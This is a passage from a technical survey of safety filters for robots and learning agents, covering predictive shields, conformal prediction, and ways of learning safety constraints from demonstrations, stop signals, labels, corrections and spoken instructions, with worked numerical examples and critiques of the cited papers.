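The robot's shield is a predictive filter whose backup plan is to brake to a halt. For each command, the shield computes every position the other car could reach if its driver took any of the listed actions. It accepts the command only if no collision is possible and both cars come to rest. Inala and colleagues prove that a robot that starts safely at rest never collides with a car whose driver meets the assumptions.

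Suppose the robot and a car behind it are both travelling at 10 m/s, and the robot brakes at 5 m/s², stopping in 10 metres. If the driver behind might never brake, no gap is large enough. If they brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, they stop within 20 metres, so a 10-metre gap is enough. If they also take a second to react, the gap has to be 20 metres. The designer has to choose these numbers, and a more optimistic choice excludes more real drivers.

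In their experiments, Inala and colleagues chose the boldest braking assumptions that caused no collisions with simulated people. In 100 simulations of each task, the shielded robot was always safe. Then 18 real people drove the other car from a keyboard. They were told to put safety first but try to reach their goal before the robot, and the shielded robot was not always safe with them. A hand-built controller that tried to predict the other car's movements was somewhat safer, but much slower. Inala and colleagues suggest using more cautious settings based on data from real drivers.

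The Tesla study gives a rough idea of what such data might look like. The drivers usually responded to a reminder within about three seconds, but in 72 of 3,858 cases they were too slow to stop the warnings from escalating. Sixteen of those escalations continued until the car locked the driver out of the system, and 12 of the 16 involved the same person. An assumption that suits the average driver could therefore fail repeatedly for one individual. Drivers may well react faster in a real emergency than to a reminder, so a model can't use these figures directly as braking times.

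### Allowing for errors in the model

A designer can also keep a detailed model and protect against its mistakes. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025) treats the person as an opponent in a game, but lets the designer limit the range of human actions the robot considers. The robot relies on its predictions when this range is narrow and is more cautious when it is wide. The method approximates the game's solution so that the robot can react in real time.

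Other researchers use data to set the margin for error, mainly through *conformal prediction*, which turns past prediction errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose a car's software predicts where pedestrians will walk, and in about 90% of a large set of recordings the pedestrian stays within 0.8 metres of the predicted path. If the next pedestrian resembles those in the recordings, there is about a 90% chance that they will also stay within that distance, so the car can plan to keep an extra 0.8 metres away. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) uses a related technique to correct the safety values in a CBF filter. In the paper's navigation experiments, this led to significantly fewer collisions than the other methods tested.

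But the people in the recordings were reacting to how the car drove at the time. With a smaller margin, the car passes closer to pedestrians, and they may behave differently. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an *endogenous distribution shift* and give conditions under which repeated measuring and adjusting converges.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, allow for the shift before they change the car's plan. Let q be the distance measured under the present plan. Suppose that a change in the car's commands moves a pedestrian's path by at most β times the size of the change. The new margin is then

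r_new = q + β × (largest change in the car's commands).

This formula is circular, because the new commands depend on the new margin. If the planner responds smoothly, the second term is at most κ·|r_new − r_old| for some constant κ. When q is smaller than the old margin and κ is below 1, the smallest safe solution is

r_new = (q + κ·r_old)/(1 + κ).

If the old margin is 2 metres, q is 0.8 metres and κ is 0.5, the new margin is 1.2 metres. The car therefore reduces its margin in stages and measures people's reactions after each stage.

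Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that, with high confidence, each new plan meets the required probability of safety. They tested the method on a simulated car and pedestrian with a safety target of 90%. When they used q itself as the new margin, the pedestrian almost always left the predicted region in the early rounds, so the guarantee no longer applied. The staged method met the target throughout. In a second simulation, with drones, every method avoided collisions, probably because the other drones had already learned to keep clear. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) develops the approach for teams of robots.

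An agent that assists an operator faces the same loop, with β describing how strongly the operator's behaviour responds to the agent's. For real people, β may be very hard to bound, because a small change in the machine's behaviour can cause a large change in the person's. A pedestrian who sees a car slow down slightly may decide to step into the road, and a wheelchair user who notices the chair correcting its course may let go of the joystick. A proof that assumes a modest β would not cover these cases.

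## How can an agent learn a safety constraint from a person's feedback?

The filters and proofs described so far start from a failure set specified in advance. The constraint is easy enough to state for a car heading towards a wall, but others are harder. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that carries food through a crowded restaurant. To avoid spills, it has to limit its speed according to how the food sits on the tray and what is happening around it. Diners also disagree about what is safe, since some feel secure with the robot a foot or two away while others want it to keep its distance.

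People also forget to mention constraints that seem obvious. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that someone who asks a household robot to make toast probably won't add that it mustn't break any plates. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to infer constraints from what people do and how they react to the robot.

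### What each kind of feedback reveals

| Feedback | What it reveals | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | One acceptable way to do the task | They must be able to do the task safely themselves |
| Stop signal | Danger is here or just ahead | They must watch all the time, and each stop ends the attempt |
| Label on one state | Whether that state is safe | They must label a great many states |
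| Label on a whole trajectory | Whether anything in it was unsafe, but not what | They give fewer labels, but have to watch the whole trajectory |
| Preference between two trajectories | Which is better, but not whether either is acceptable | They must compare attempts that may be equally bad |
| Directional correction, such as "more to the left" | Which way to change the present action | They must watch and react in time |

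People differ in how early they stop a robot, so a stop signal doesn't show exactly where the danger begins. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model this with the formula

P(stop) = 1 − exp(−α·D),

where D is the total danger the person expects if the agent carries on, with distant danger counting for less, and α describes how cautious the person is. If α is 1, a person stops the agent 39% of the time when D is 0.5 and 86% of the time when D is 2. The agent uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the stops, and from the stretches without one, to the states that are probably dangerous.

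To check the formula, they showed 100 volunteers nine recordings of a simulated robot and asked when they would have stopped it. They report the timings for four of the nine. In three of those, the formula came close to the typical human answer for at least one setting of the weight given to distant danger.

When an agent learns from preferences, the main difficulty is separating safety from everything else a person likes. According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), earlier methods use different kinds of preference labels for the task and for safety. The paper instead starts from ordinary preferences that mix several unknown objectives.

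Most research on corrections has tried to infer rewards from them. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes methods that treat a push on a robot as evidence of what the person wants, and adds the option of moving objects in the scene instead. But a learned reward isn't a constraint, because it can only penalise danger.

### Forbidden or merely unrewarding?

An agent can't tell from avoidance alone whether something is forbidden. This is called the *identification problem*. Suppose the wheelchair's user never crosses a rug. The wheels might catch on it, or the user might never have had a reason to go there. Recordings of the chair's movements could look the same in both cases.

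An agent can infer a constraint more easily if it knows what the user was trying to achieve. Kim and colleagues assume that the agent knows the reward for each task, so it can work out what somebody who cared only about the task would have done. If the quickest way to the exit crosses a rug and the user takes a longer route around it, the detour suggests that the rug is forbidden. A route that misses the rug is no evidence of a constraint if the quickest way was nowhere near it.

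One algorithm alternates between finding the best policy under its current guess at the constraint and picking the constraint that best separates the policies found so far from the expert's behaviour. With only one task, this can produce a constraint that forbids everything the expert didn't do.

Demonstrations of several tasks make this less likely. If the user crosses the tiled floor on the way to the fridge, the tiles must be allowed, even though the user didn't step on them on the way to the exit. A detour around the rug on a third task would be further evidence that the rug is forbidden.

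Identifying the constraint exactly takes far more data. Kim and colleagues give a sufficient condition, which requires as many expert policies as there are state-action pairs. Each policy must reach the limit set by the constraint, and none may be a mixture of the others. A 10 × 10 grid with four moves in each state would need 400 such policies.

They consider exact recovery unrealistic and prove a weaker result for a single task. If the true constraint is among those the program considers, the program will find a constraint that leads to a policy with at least the expert's reward. That policy may break the true constraint slightly more than the expert did, but the excess shrinks towards zero as the program keeps running. The result doesn't ensure that the constraint will suit a new task.

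### Safe mixtures of demonstrations

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) learn constraints from demonstrations without knowing the rewards. They first show why inferring a reward by inverse reinforcement learning can be unsafe here. For example, a courier might choose between a fast route with a 20% crash risk and a slow route with none. If the permitted risk is 10%, the best policy takes each route half the time. A reward function can explain this behaviour only by scoring the two routes equally, but then a policy that always takes the fast route scores just as well, despite its 20% risk.

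Their own method describes each demonstrator by expected totals per trip, such as time spent speeding. Suppose one safe driver averages 2 seconds of speeding and 6 seconds of following too closely per trip, and another averages 6 and 2. A policy that averages 4 and 4 is also safe, because it satisfies any limit on a weighted sum of these totals that both drivers satisfy. The crash in the pillar example came from averaging steering commands, not totals over whole trips.

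The agent may therefore use any policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals. Lindner and colleagues prove that every such policy is safe, provided the demonstrators were safe and the true constraints are limits on weighted sums of the listed quantities. They also prove that this is the largest set of policies anyone could know to be safe from the demonstrations alone, because for any policy outside it, some constraint consistent with all the demonstrations would make that policy unsafe.

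The result is very cautious. In the example, it excludes a driver who spends 3 seconds speeding and 3 seconds tailgating, even though both figures are below the demonstrators' averages. This happens because the method doesn't assume that less speeding or less tailgating is safer. Kim and colleagues object that the agent can only replay mixtures of past behaviour, so it may do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues partly answer this by proving that the lost reward falls to zero as demonstrations accumulate, if the demonstrators are close to optimal and the new tasks resemble the old ones. Their constraints limit only expected totals, so a policy that counts as safe may still speed or tailgate a lot on some trips.

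### Learning from labels on whole attempts

Demonstrations are hard to get when the robot's body is very different from the person's. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) instead ask an evaluator to label the robot's own attempts. The evaluator watches a recording and marks each segment as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. A segment can range from a single state to the whole attempt.

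The program then has to work out which state was to blame. It gives every state in a segment that segment's label and trains a classifier on the result. Ideally, the classifier's estimate that a state is safe is

p = (appearances in safe segments) / (all appearances),

and the program treats the state as unsafe if p is below one half. A state that appears 30 times in safe segments and 10 times in unsafe ones gets 0.75 and counts as safe. A harmless state next to a hazard might appear 5 times in safe segments and 15 times in unsafe ones, so the program wrongly counts it as unsafe.

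If the labels are correct, the classifier can't mistake an unsafe state for a safe one, because an unsafe state never appears in a segment labelled safe. Chirra and colleagues use this to prove that any policy that is safe under the learned costs is also safe under the true ones. The proof assumes that the labelled data cover every state and that the classifier reaches the ideal estimate. Both assumptions may fail when the classifier is a neural network trained on limited data.

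To save the evaluator's time, the program shows only recordings that contain enough states it hasn't shown before. It makes fewer requests for feedback as the agent's behaviour settles. In a comparison of ways to choose recordings, this method used about 1,950 requests and beat the alternatives, which were allowed up to 2,000.

The table compares agents trained on labels for whole attempts with agents that knew the true costs. The scores are rewards, and the percentages show how often the agent broke the constraint.

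| Simulated task | Labels only (average) | True costs known (best run) |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, restricted area | 36.4, 1.9% | 45.3, 0.4% |
| Car robot, restricted area | 9.4, 0.5% | 14.3, 0.8% |
| Two-legged walker, speed limit | 2,783, 0.05% | 2,947, 0.2% |
| Running "cheetah", speed limit | 2,113, 0.06% | 2,787, 0.4% |

The label-trained agents came within about 80% of the informed agents' performance on seven of 11 benchmark tasks. The car's low score reflects the bias towards caution. The costs learned from the point robot also worked for a simulated four-legged robot. When trained with them, it broke the constraint 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% when trained with the true costs, though it also earned less reward.

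These results are less encouraging for tasks with small obstacles, where the robot touches a hazard so briefly that the evaluator had to label every state. That removes much of the benefit of learning from sparse feedback. A script also supplied all the labels without error, and Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that real people would make mistakes. Low and Kumar (2025) study the same problem in *TRACES*, working out which steps were unsafe from sparse feedback when nobody has defined safety in advance.

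### Cutting away the wrong constraints

The method of Xie and colleagues learns the safety constraint while the robot is moving. A person who sees the robot heading toward danger pushes it in a better direction, and the robot immediately updates its estimate of what is safe. The method uses only the direction of the push, so the person doesn't have to judge how far the robot should move.

The robot uses *model predictive control* (MPC), which means that it plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. Its constraint on a planned movement ξ is a weighted sum of features,

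g(ξ) = φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θᵣφᵣ(ξ) ≤ 0.

The features φ are known functions of the movement, such as the height or tilt of a robot's hand. The r weights θ are unknown. For each plan, the robot minimises

B = J(ξ) − γ·ln(−g(ξ)),

where J is the cost of the task and γ is a positive constant. The second term grows without limit as the plan approaches the edge of what the constraint allows, so the robot keeps some margin.

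Each correction gives the robot two pieces of information. The person's push should lower B when B is calculated with the person's own weights, so the robot can rule out any weights for which the push would raise B. The person should also have pushed before the robot did anything unsafe, so the robot's current plan must still satisfy the person's constraint.

The simplest example is a speed limit of 1/w metres per second, written as the constraint w × speed − 1 ≤ 0, where the person's w is unknown but lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The robot uses the estimate w = 1, which gives a limit of 1 metre per second, and travels at 0.9. The person then pushes it to go faster. Since 0.9 was already the best speed for w = 1, the person's w must be smaller than 1, and the range shrinks to between 0.5 and 1.

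The next guess for w is 0.75, which gives a speed limit of 1.33 metres per second, and the robot travels at 1.2. This time the person slows it down, so w must be above 0.75. If 1.2 was still acceptable, w must also be below 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83, and two corrections have narrowed the speed limit to between 1.2 and 1.33 metres per second.

With several weights, the starting range is a box, and each correction cuts it along a flat surface through the robot's current guess. If the guess is near the edge, the cut may remove very little, so the robot should guess near the middle. Finding the exact centre of mass takes a lot of computation, so Xie and colleagues instead use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining space, which a standard convex optimisation can find quickly.

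### How many corrections are enough?

Xie and colleagues state that a cut through this centre leaves at most 1 − 1/r of the volume. After i corrections, the remaining volume is then at most (1 − 1/r)^i times the original volume V₀. Suppose the weights that would satisfy the person include a ball of radius ρ. Correct cuts never remove any of this ball, so the remaining volume can't fall below the ball's volume. The robot must therefore find acceptable weights within

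K = ln(τ_r·ρ^r / V₀) / ln(1 − 1/r)

corrections, rounded up, where τ_r is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions.

For three weights between −5 and 5, the box has a volume of 10³ = 1,000, and a ball of radius 0.5 has a volume of about 0.52. The formula gives ln(0.00052)/ln(2/3) ≈ 18.6, so 19 corrections are enough. With ten weights and the same range and radius, the bound rises to 276 corrections. More features let the robot represent more kinds of constraint, but they make the guarantee much weaker.

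The stated rate slightly overstates how quickly the remaining space shrinks with two or three weights, so the bound of 19 is approximate. With two weights, for example, the remaining space can be a triangle, and a cut through its centre parallel to one side can leave 5/9 of the area instead of the stated half.

In a simulation with two weights, the robot needed an average of 11.8 corrections over 50 runs. The formula gives a bound of 16, but the paper reports 17.28 because its calculation leaves out a factor of π. A comparison method that also used the size of each correction needed about 240 corrections.

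The bound limits the number of corrections, but it doesn't keep the robot safe while it learns. The robot may still leave the region the person considers safe. If it does, the person has to press an emergency stop and restart it somewhere safe.

### When no constraint fits the person

The bound assumes that the starting box contains acceptable weights. If it doesn't, the corrections keep pointing to weights outside the box. Xie and colleagues prove that the remaining space then shrinks towards the box's edge and its volume falls to zero.

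After the maximum number of corrections, the robot can therefore check whether its final guess is within a small distance of the edge of the box. If so, it reports that it probably can't represent what the person wants. In one simulation, the true weights were 0.6 and 1, but the box only went up to 0.8. The guesses moved steadily towards the edge, and the program stopped after seven corrections.

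The proof is about infinitely many corrections, so the test is only a sign that something is wrong, and an acceptable weight near the edge could also trigger it. More importantly, the theorem applies only when the person's constraint uses the same features as the robot's, with weights outside the box. If the robot's features describe only its position and the person cares about its speed, the theorem does not guarantee that the guesses will end up at the edge.

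### Tests with people and a pouring robot

Fifteen people tried the method in two simulated games, giving corrections with a keyboard. In one, they taught a drone to fly through a gate whose position it wasn't given. In the other, they taught a robot arm to pass its hand through a narrow slot. The same people then pushed a real arm with their hands to teach it to pour water into a sink while moving past the sink.

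| Task | Trials per person | Success rate | Average corrections in successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and gate | 10 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Simulated arm and slot | 10 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Real arm pouring water | 5 | 84.0% | 6.9 |

These are good results for so little feedback, but the theory explains little of them. The drone's constraint had 20 weights, each between −80 and 100. Even with a generous target radius of 10, the formula gives an upper bound of about 1,200 corrections. A trial counted as a failure after 25, so people in the successful trials were happy with the constraint after far fewer corrections than the bound.

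The drone also learned less than its success rate suggests. All its targets were above the gate, so almost all the corrections came near the top edge, and the learned boundary matched only that edge. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if its target is below the gate. This is another case of the identification problem, and their remedy, training on more varied tasks, is similar to that of Kim and colleagues.

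In the pouring test, the spout stayed sealed while people taught the arm. After the teaching, a trial counted as a success if more than 50 grams of water went into the sink. This measures whether the arm completed the task, but doesn't directly measure how much it spilled.

### What the method assumes about the person

The first assumption is that corrections point the right way on average. This is fairly mild, since half of all possible directions count as right. But each correction permanently cuts away some candidate constraints, and a wrong one can remove every acceptable constraint. Xie and colleagues found that mistaken corrections were the main reason for failed trials. In one drone trial, a participant wrongly pushed the drone up at the start and could never bring it back down. The researchers suggest loosening each cut slightly or filtering out suspicious corrections, but they did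 not test either idea.

The second assumption is that people act before the robot breaks their constraint. Suppose the person in the speed example had a limit of 1.1 metres per second, so the robot was already going too fast when they slowed it down from 1.2. The program would still take 1.2 as acceptable and discard the true limit. A person who reacts half a second late could teach the robot a constraint that is too loose. Starting with a cautious guess helps. The drone, for example, began by refusing to approach the gate at all.

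Xie and colleagues claim too much when they say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first method to learn safety constraints from human feedback. Poletti and colleagues had published their work on stop signals the year before, and Xie and colleagues adapt it as one of their comparison methods. *Learning Constraints on Autonomous Behavior from Proactive Feedback* (Basich, Mahmud and Zilberstein, 2023) also came earlier. In their conclusion, Xie and colleagues make a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that theirs is the first *certifiable* method for learning constraints during operation. The conference paper on stop signals has no bound on how much feedback the agent needs.

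*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) later applied the same kind of cutting to rewards. Each preference between two trajectories rules out the reward weights that would rank them in the opposite order.

### Stating a constraint in words

A person who tells a robot "don't go under the standing desk" makes clear that going there is forbidden, not merely unrewarding. The robot still has to work out what the words refer to and how to obey them.

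Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, turn a person's instruction into a safety constraint in three steps. A language model converts the instruction into a short form that lists the type of constraint, the object, the distance to keep and the maximum speed. A vision system finds the object and marks the forbidden region on a map. A predictive filter then enforces the constraint. People can read and check the form before the robot relies on it.

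The language model produced a correct form in 52 of 60 attempts and a request for clarification in the other eight. In simulation, the robot obeyed the spoken rule in 93% to 100% of trials, depending on the type of instruction. It reached its goal in 92% of trials when told not to go beneath something, but in 60% when given vague instructions such as "be extra careful near stairs", mostly because it ran out of time. The simulations assumed perfect sensors. Feng and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee of safety, because the filter samples a limited number of movements over a short period.

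Other systems add constraints over time. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes a robot planner that selects the rules relevant to each task from an explicit collection. A separate inspection program proposes new rules, and the system adds them after a reviewing step approves the feedback.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, train a single neural network as the safety filter for many instructions. The network takes camera images and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box" and estimates the safety value of each action. In a simulated task where an arm had to move a block, the filter cut the rate of collisions with the named objects from 76% to 46%. In a wiping task, the rate fell only from 84% to 72%.

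The filter responds to the wording of the instruction. When the arm headed straight for an object in the first task, it touched the object 26% of the time if the instruction named that object and 74% if it didn't. With objects the filter had never seen in training, the figures were 52% and 60%, so most of the difference disappeared. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter is not guaranteed to follow the instruction.

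Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, could detect when a robot had broken a spoken rule. The best of the 11 models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly classified 95.2% of the safe scenes but only 56.4% of the violations, so the researchers trained their filter with exact distances from the simulator. For these tasks, a person still had to define a violation mathematically before the robot could learn to avoid it.

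## What can be guaranteed when the constraint or the filter has been learned?

A safety filter's proof assumes that the machine's model, the constraint and the safe set are exact, but learning only approximates them. A constraint inferred from a person's corrections may be slightly too loose, and the neural network in the racing filter only estimates the safety value V.

Small errors can add up because the invariance argument relies on the safe set at every step. Suppose a learned function is always within 1 cm of the true V. A fallback policy that picks the action with the best learned value may overrate that action by 1 cm and underrate the truly best one by 1 cm, so it can lose 2 cm of margin per step. If a car starts with V = 50 cm and takes ten steps a second, the error bound guarantees its safety for only 2.5 seconds.

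### What a clean test record shows

The simplest response is to test the finished system. If it fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of N trials without a failure is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN).

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the probability of no failures in N trials is about e^(−pN), which falls to 5% when pN = ln 20 ≈ 3. After N trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. This limit is about 10% after 30 trials and about 0.1% after 3,000. One failure in the N trials raises it to about 4.7/N.

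The rule needs no model of the machine, so it works for any learned filter, as long as the trials resemble later use and nobody retrains the filter afterwards.

### Turning stop signals into warnings

A system can also use recorded failures to predict where new ones are likely. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses a person's stop signals to build a warning system that flags a chosen fraction of future failures. The person watches the robot, usually in simulation, and stops it when it becomes unsafe. The program stores the state at each stop and later warns whenever the robot comes close enough to one of these states.

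Conformal prediction determines how close is close enough. For each of the n recorded failures, the program measures the distance to its nearest neighbour among the others. If the next failure comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its own distance is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1. The chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest recorded distance is therefore at least k/(n + 1). To miss at most a fraction ε of failures, the program uses the distance ranked

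k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With nine recorded failures and a target of 80%, k is 8. If the eighth-smallest distance is 40 cm, the system warns whenever the robot comes within 40 cm of a recorded failure.

Strictly, the ranking argument requires recalculating every distance with the new state included. Feldman and colleagues prove that the program can skip this step, because an extra point can only shorten the other distances. The same failures can then both define the warning region and calibrate it, which helps when failures are few.

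The number of recorded failures still has a minimum, since k can't be larger than n. Flagging 95% of failures takes at least 19 recorded ones, and flagging 99% takes at least 99. Failures are slow to collect from a good agent. If it fails once in 1,000 runs, somebody has to watch about 19,000 runs to see 19 failures.

The 95% is also an average over all the sets of failures the person might have recorded. In a simpler version that scores each failure with a fixed formula, with 19 recorded failures, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9^19) that the system will flag fewer than 90% of future failures.

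The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so an alarm that never stops would satisfy it. To reduce false alarms, Feldman and colleagues also use recordings of safe runs and compare the distance to the nearest failure with the distance to the nearest safe state. Under the guarantee, a warning counts as a success even if it comes at the moment the robot becomes unsafe, so the person should stop the robot early or mark a state a few steps before the failure.

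In one test, a simulated drone flew among obstacles its controller had no information about, and 52% of its flights crashed. The researchers used 25 crashes to build a system that should catch at least 80% of failures, which would leave at most 0.2 × 52% ≈ 10% of flights crashing without a warning. None of the 50 test flights with the system crashed, which by the 3/N rule shows a crash rate below about 6%.

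A second drone used a camera to steer through a gate. One researcher watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 that seemed unlikely to make it through. The program reduced each image to 400 numbers before measuring distances. Over 20 random splits of the data, each using 30 stopped flights and 100 safe ones to build the system, the average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. Because only one person labelled the flights, the test shows that the system can reproduce that person's judgement, including any oversights.

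### When warnings change the failures

The ranking argument no longer holds if future failures differ from the recorded ones. Let d be the *total variation distance* between the old and new failures, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. The guaranteed fraction then falls by

n/(n + 1) × (2d − d²).

With 25 recorded failures and d = 0.1, a 95% guarantee drops to about 77%. Feldman and colleagues first recorded crashes only from flights that started in one half of a room. The system then missed many more crashes as more flights started in the other half. When a quarter of the recorded flights started in the other half, the miss rate stayed near its 5% target.

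A warning system can itself cause such a shift. If the drone always plans paths that avoid the warning region, every remaining crash happens outside that region, without a warning. Feldman and colleagues instead leave the original controller in charge until its planned path enters the region, and then steer the drone towards a recorded safe flight. Until the switch, the drone behaves as it did in the recordings, so the warnings stay calibrated.

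| Controller | Crash rate in simulation |
|---|---|
| Original | 52% |
| Always plans around the warning region | 32% |
| Pays a penalty for entering the region | 30% |
| Switches to a policy that minimises a learned risk estimate | 50% |
| Switches to a recorded safe flight after a warning | 14% |

The system in this test was designed to miss at most 10% of failures, so with a perfect backup the crash rate would have been about 5%. The actual rate was 14%, because the guarantee covers the warning but not the backup's ability to prevent a crash. In a larger comparison with 20 sets of training data, the crash rate came closer to the target.

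For the same reason, an operator could take over at each warning without invalidating the calibration. Retraining the agent on those takeovers, however, would probably change where it fails, so somebody would have to record the new agent's failures and recalibrate the system.

### Learning how the machine moves

A predictive filter can use a learned model of the machine if it allows for the model's errors. A *Gaussian process* suits this because it gives each prediction as a bell curve, narrow near recorded data and wide where data are scarce. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) combines such a model with a simple backup controller. It represents each predicted state as an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability, and the backup plan must pass the usual check throughout every ellipsoid.

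The proof adds up the risks of the individual steps. If each step has a permitted risk of 0.0001, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with probability at least 0.9. The designer needs some advance knowledge of the machine to supply the backup controller and a region in which that controller can keep the machine indefinitely. The proof also assumes that the learned model's error estimates are reliable and that the true uncertainty is close to a bell curve.

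Another weakness is that Goodall sets the size of the ellipsoids with a formula for one variable, although a state usually has several. With two variables and an intended risk of 0.001%, the resulting ellipse leaves out about 0.011% of cases, so the stated safety probabilities may be too high.

At the end of training, the filter kept the machine safe in every evaluation on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs per task. Violations occurred early in training, before the model had enough data to estimate its errors well. The guarantee therefore holds only once the model is accurate, but an agent most needs a filter at the start of training.

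In a system with discrete states, the transition probabilities are often unknown. The robust shields described earlier replace each probability with a range estimated from samples. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) keep updating the estimates and the shield while the agent learns. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.

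Early in training, a learned shield can't distinguish a dangerous action from an untried one, and if it blocks both, the agent never collects the data that would show the difference. So 5% of the time, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent pick at random from all actions, including those the shield would block. Training therefore has no safety guarantee, though in most of their environments the agent had about as few violations as one whose shield used the true probabilities.

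Brorholt and colleagues compare three ways of estimating the probabilities, and only one has a guarantee for a finite amount of data. It uses Hoeffding's inequality and needs a lot of data. Suppose a model has 1,000 uncertain transitions and the designer wants 90% confidence that every estimated range contains the true probability. To estimate each probability to within 0.02, the agent must try every action about 12,400 times in every state. By default, they use an estimator that learns faster but lacks this guarantee.

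They tested the shields on five simulated environments with 202 to 2,000 states. The shields limited risk to 5% over the next 100 steps, except in states where no action met that limit. The final policies had violations in 0% to 8.3% of episodes. In one environment, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, violations occurred in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and 3.9% with one.

Violations also depended on how far ahead the shield looked. In another environment, the agent chose between a safe road and a riskier, more rewarding one, each 100 steps long. Shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead let it take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes ended in a violation. With a look-ahead of 100 steps, no episodes did.

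In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) compute the safe set itself from data. From each state in the set, some policy keeps the agent inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. They assume a *linear MDP*, in which the probability of each outcome is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. Their algorithm estimates the agent's chance of staying inside from each state, subtracts a margin for uncertainty, and removes the states where the result is below 1 − ε. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove.

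A set found this way may look safe only by chance, since the search selects whatever appears safe in that sample. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use one dataset to find the safe set and a second, independent one to certify it. They prove that if the set passes the second check, it has the required safety probability with a chosen level of confidence. The proof would not hold if they reused the first dataset for the check.

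The experiments used a version of Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. It has only two state variables, position and speed, which were divided into a grid of 6,000 points. For each of two learning algorithms, the shield raised the number of training runs without a violation from 9 out of 30 to all 30. With the shield, one algorithm reached the goal in more runs (28 instead of 23) and the other in fewer (20 instead of 23). Thirty runs without a violation show only that fewer than about 10% of such runs would contain one. The experiments also set the uncertainty margin with a tuning parameter instead of the confidence level in the theorem, so they test the shield but not the theorem's guarantee.

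### Checking the network itself

A worst-case guarantee requires checking every state, which *formal verification* tries to do by mathematical proof. For a learned safety function, an engineer can try to prove that every state with a non-negative value is outside the failure set, and that the fallback action always leads from such a state to another state with a non-negative value. If both hold, these states form a safe region, however far the learned function is from the true V.

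Many networks consist of units that output either zero or their input, whichever is larger. As a tiny example, take

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5)

and suppose the engineer wants to prove that y is never negative for x between 0 and 2. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1.5. Treating them separately gives only y ≥ −1.5, which proves nothing. But if x is at most 0.5, the second term is zero and y = x. If x is larger, y is exactly 0.5. Splitting the problem into these two cases completes the proof.

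Each unit can double the number of cases, so 20 units can produce about a million and 300 units about 10^90. Verification programs rule out most cases without examining them one by one, but no known method is fast for every network. Whether a proof is feasible also depends on the property, because some are much easier to prove than others. The engineer also needs a model of the machine to check where the fallback action leads. The racing filter was built without access to the simulator's equations, so its builders couldn't have carried out such a proof even for a small network.

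Checking a fallback plan while the machine is running avoids much of this work. Goodall points out that the engineer can then verify a simple backup controller instead of the learned policy. The network can be any size because the filter tests each proposed action. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the plan.

However, a weak backup controller restricts a capable agent. In one of Goodall's ten tasks, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables had to hop forward. The region where the linear backup controller could keep it upright was so small that the filter overrode the agent at every step. The robot never fell, but it earned reward only for staying upright, not for hopping. Goodall concludes that more complex machines may need richer or learned backup controllers, which would bring back the problem of verifying them.

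### Rare events

The methods that rely on probabilities need accurate estimates of how likely rare events are. *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems* (Cheng, 2021), a Caltech doctoral thesis, tests whether common models can provide these estimates for human drivers. If a car has a given chance of a safety violation in every two seconds, the average time between violations is as follows.

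| Chance of a violation in two seconds | Average driving time between violations |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 33 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 23 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 6.3 years |

Cheng estimates that human drivers achieve the last of these or better. The lowest risk he found in earlier work on safe planning around people was about 1 in 1,000.

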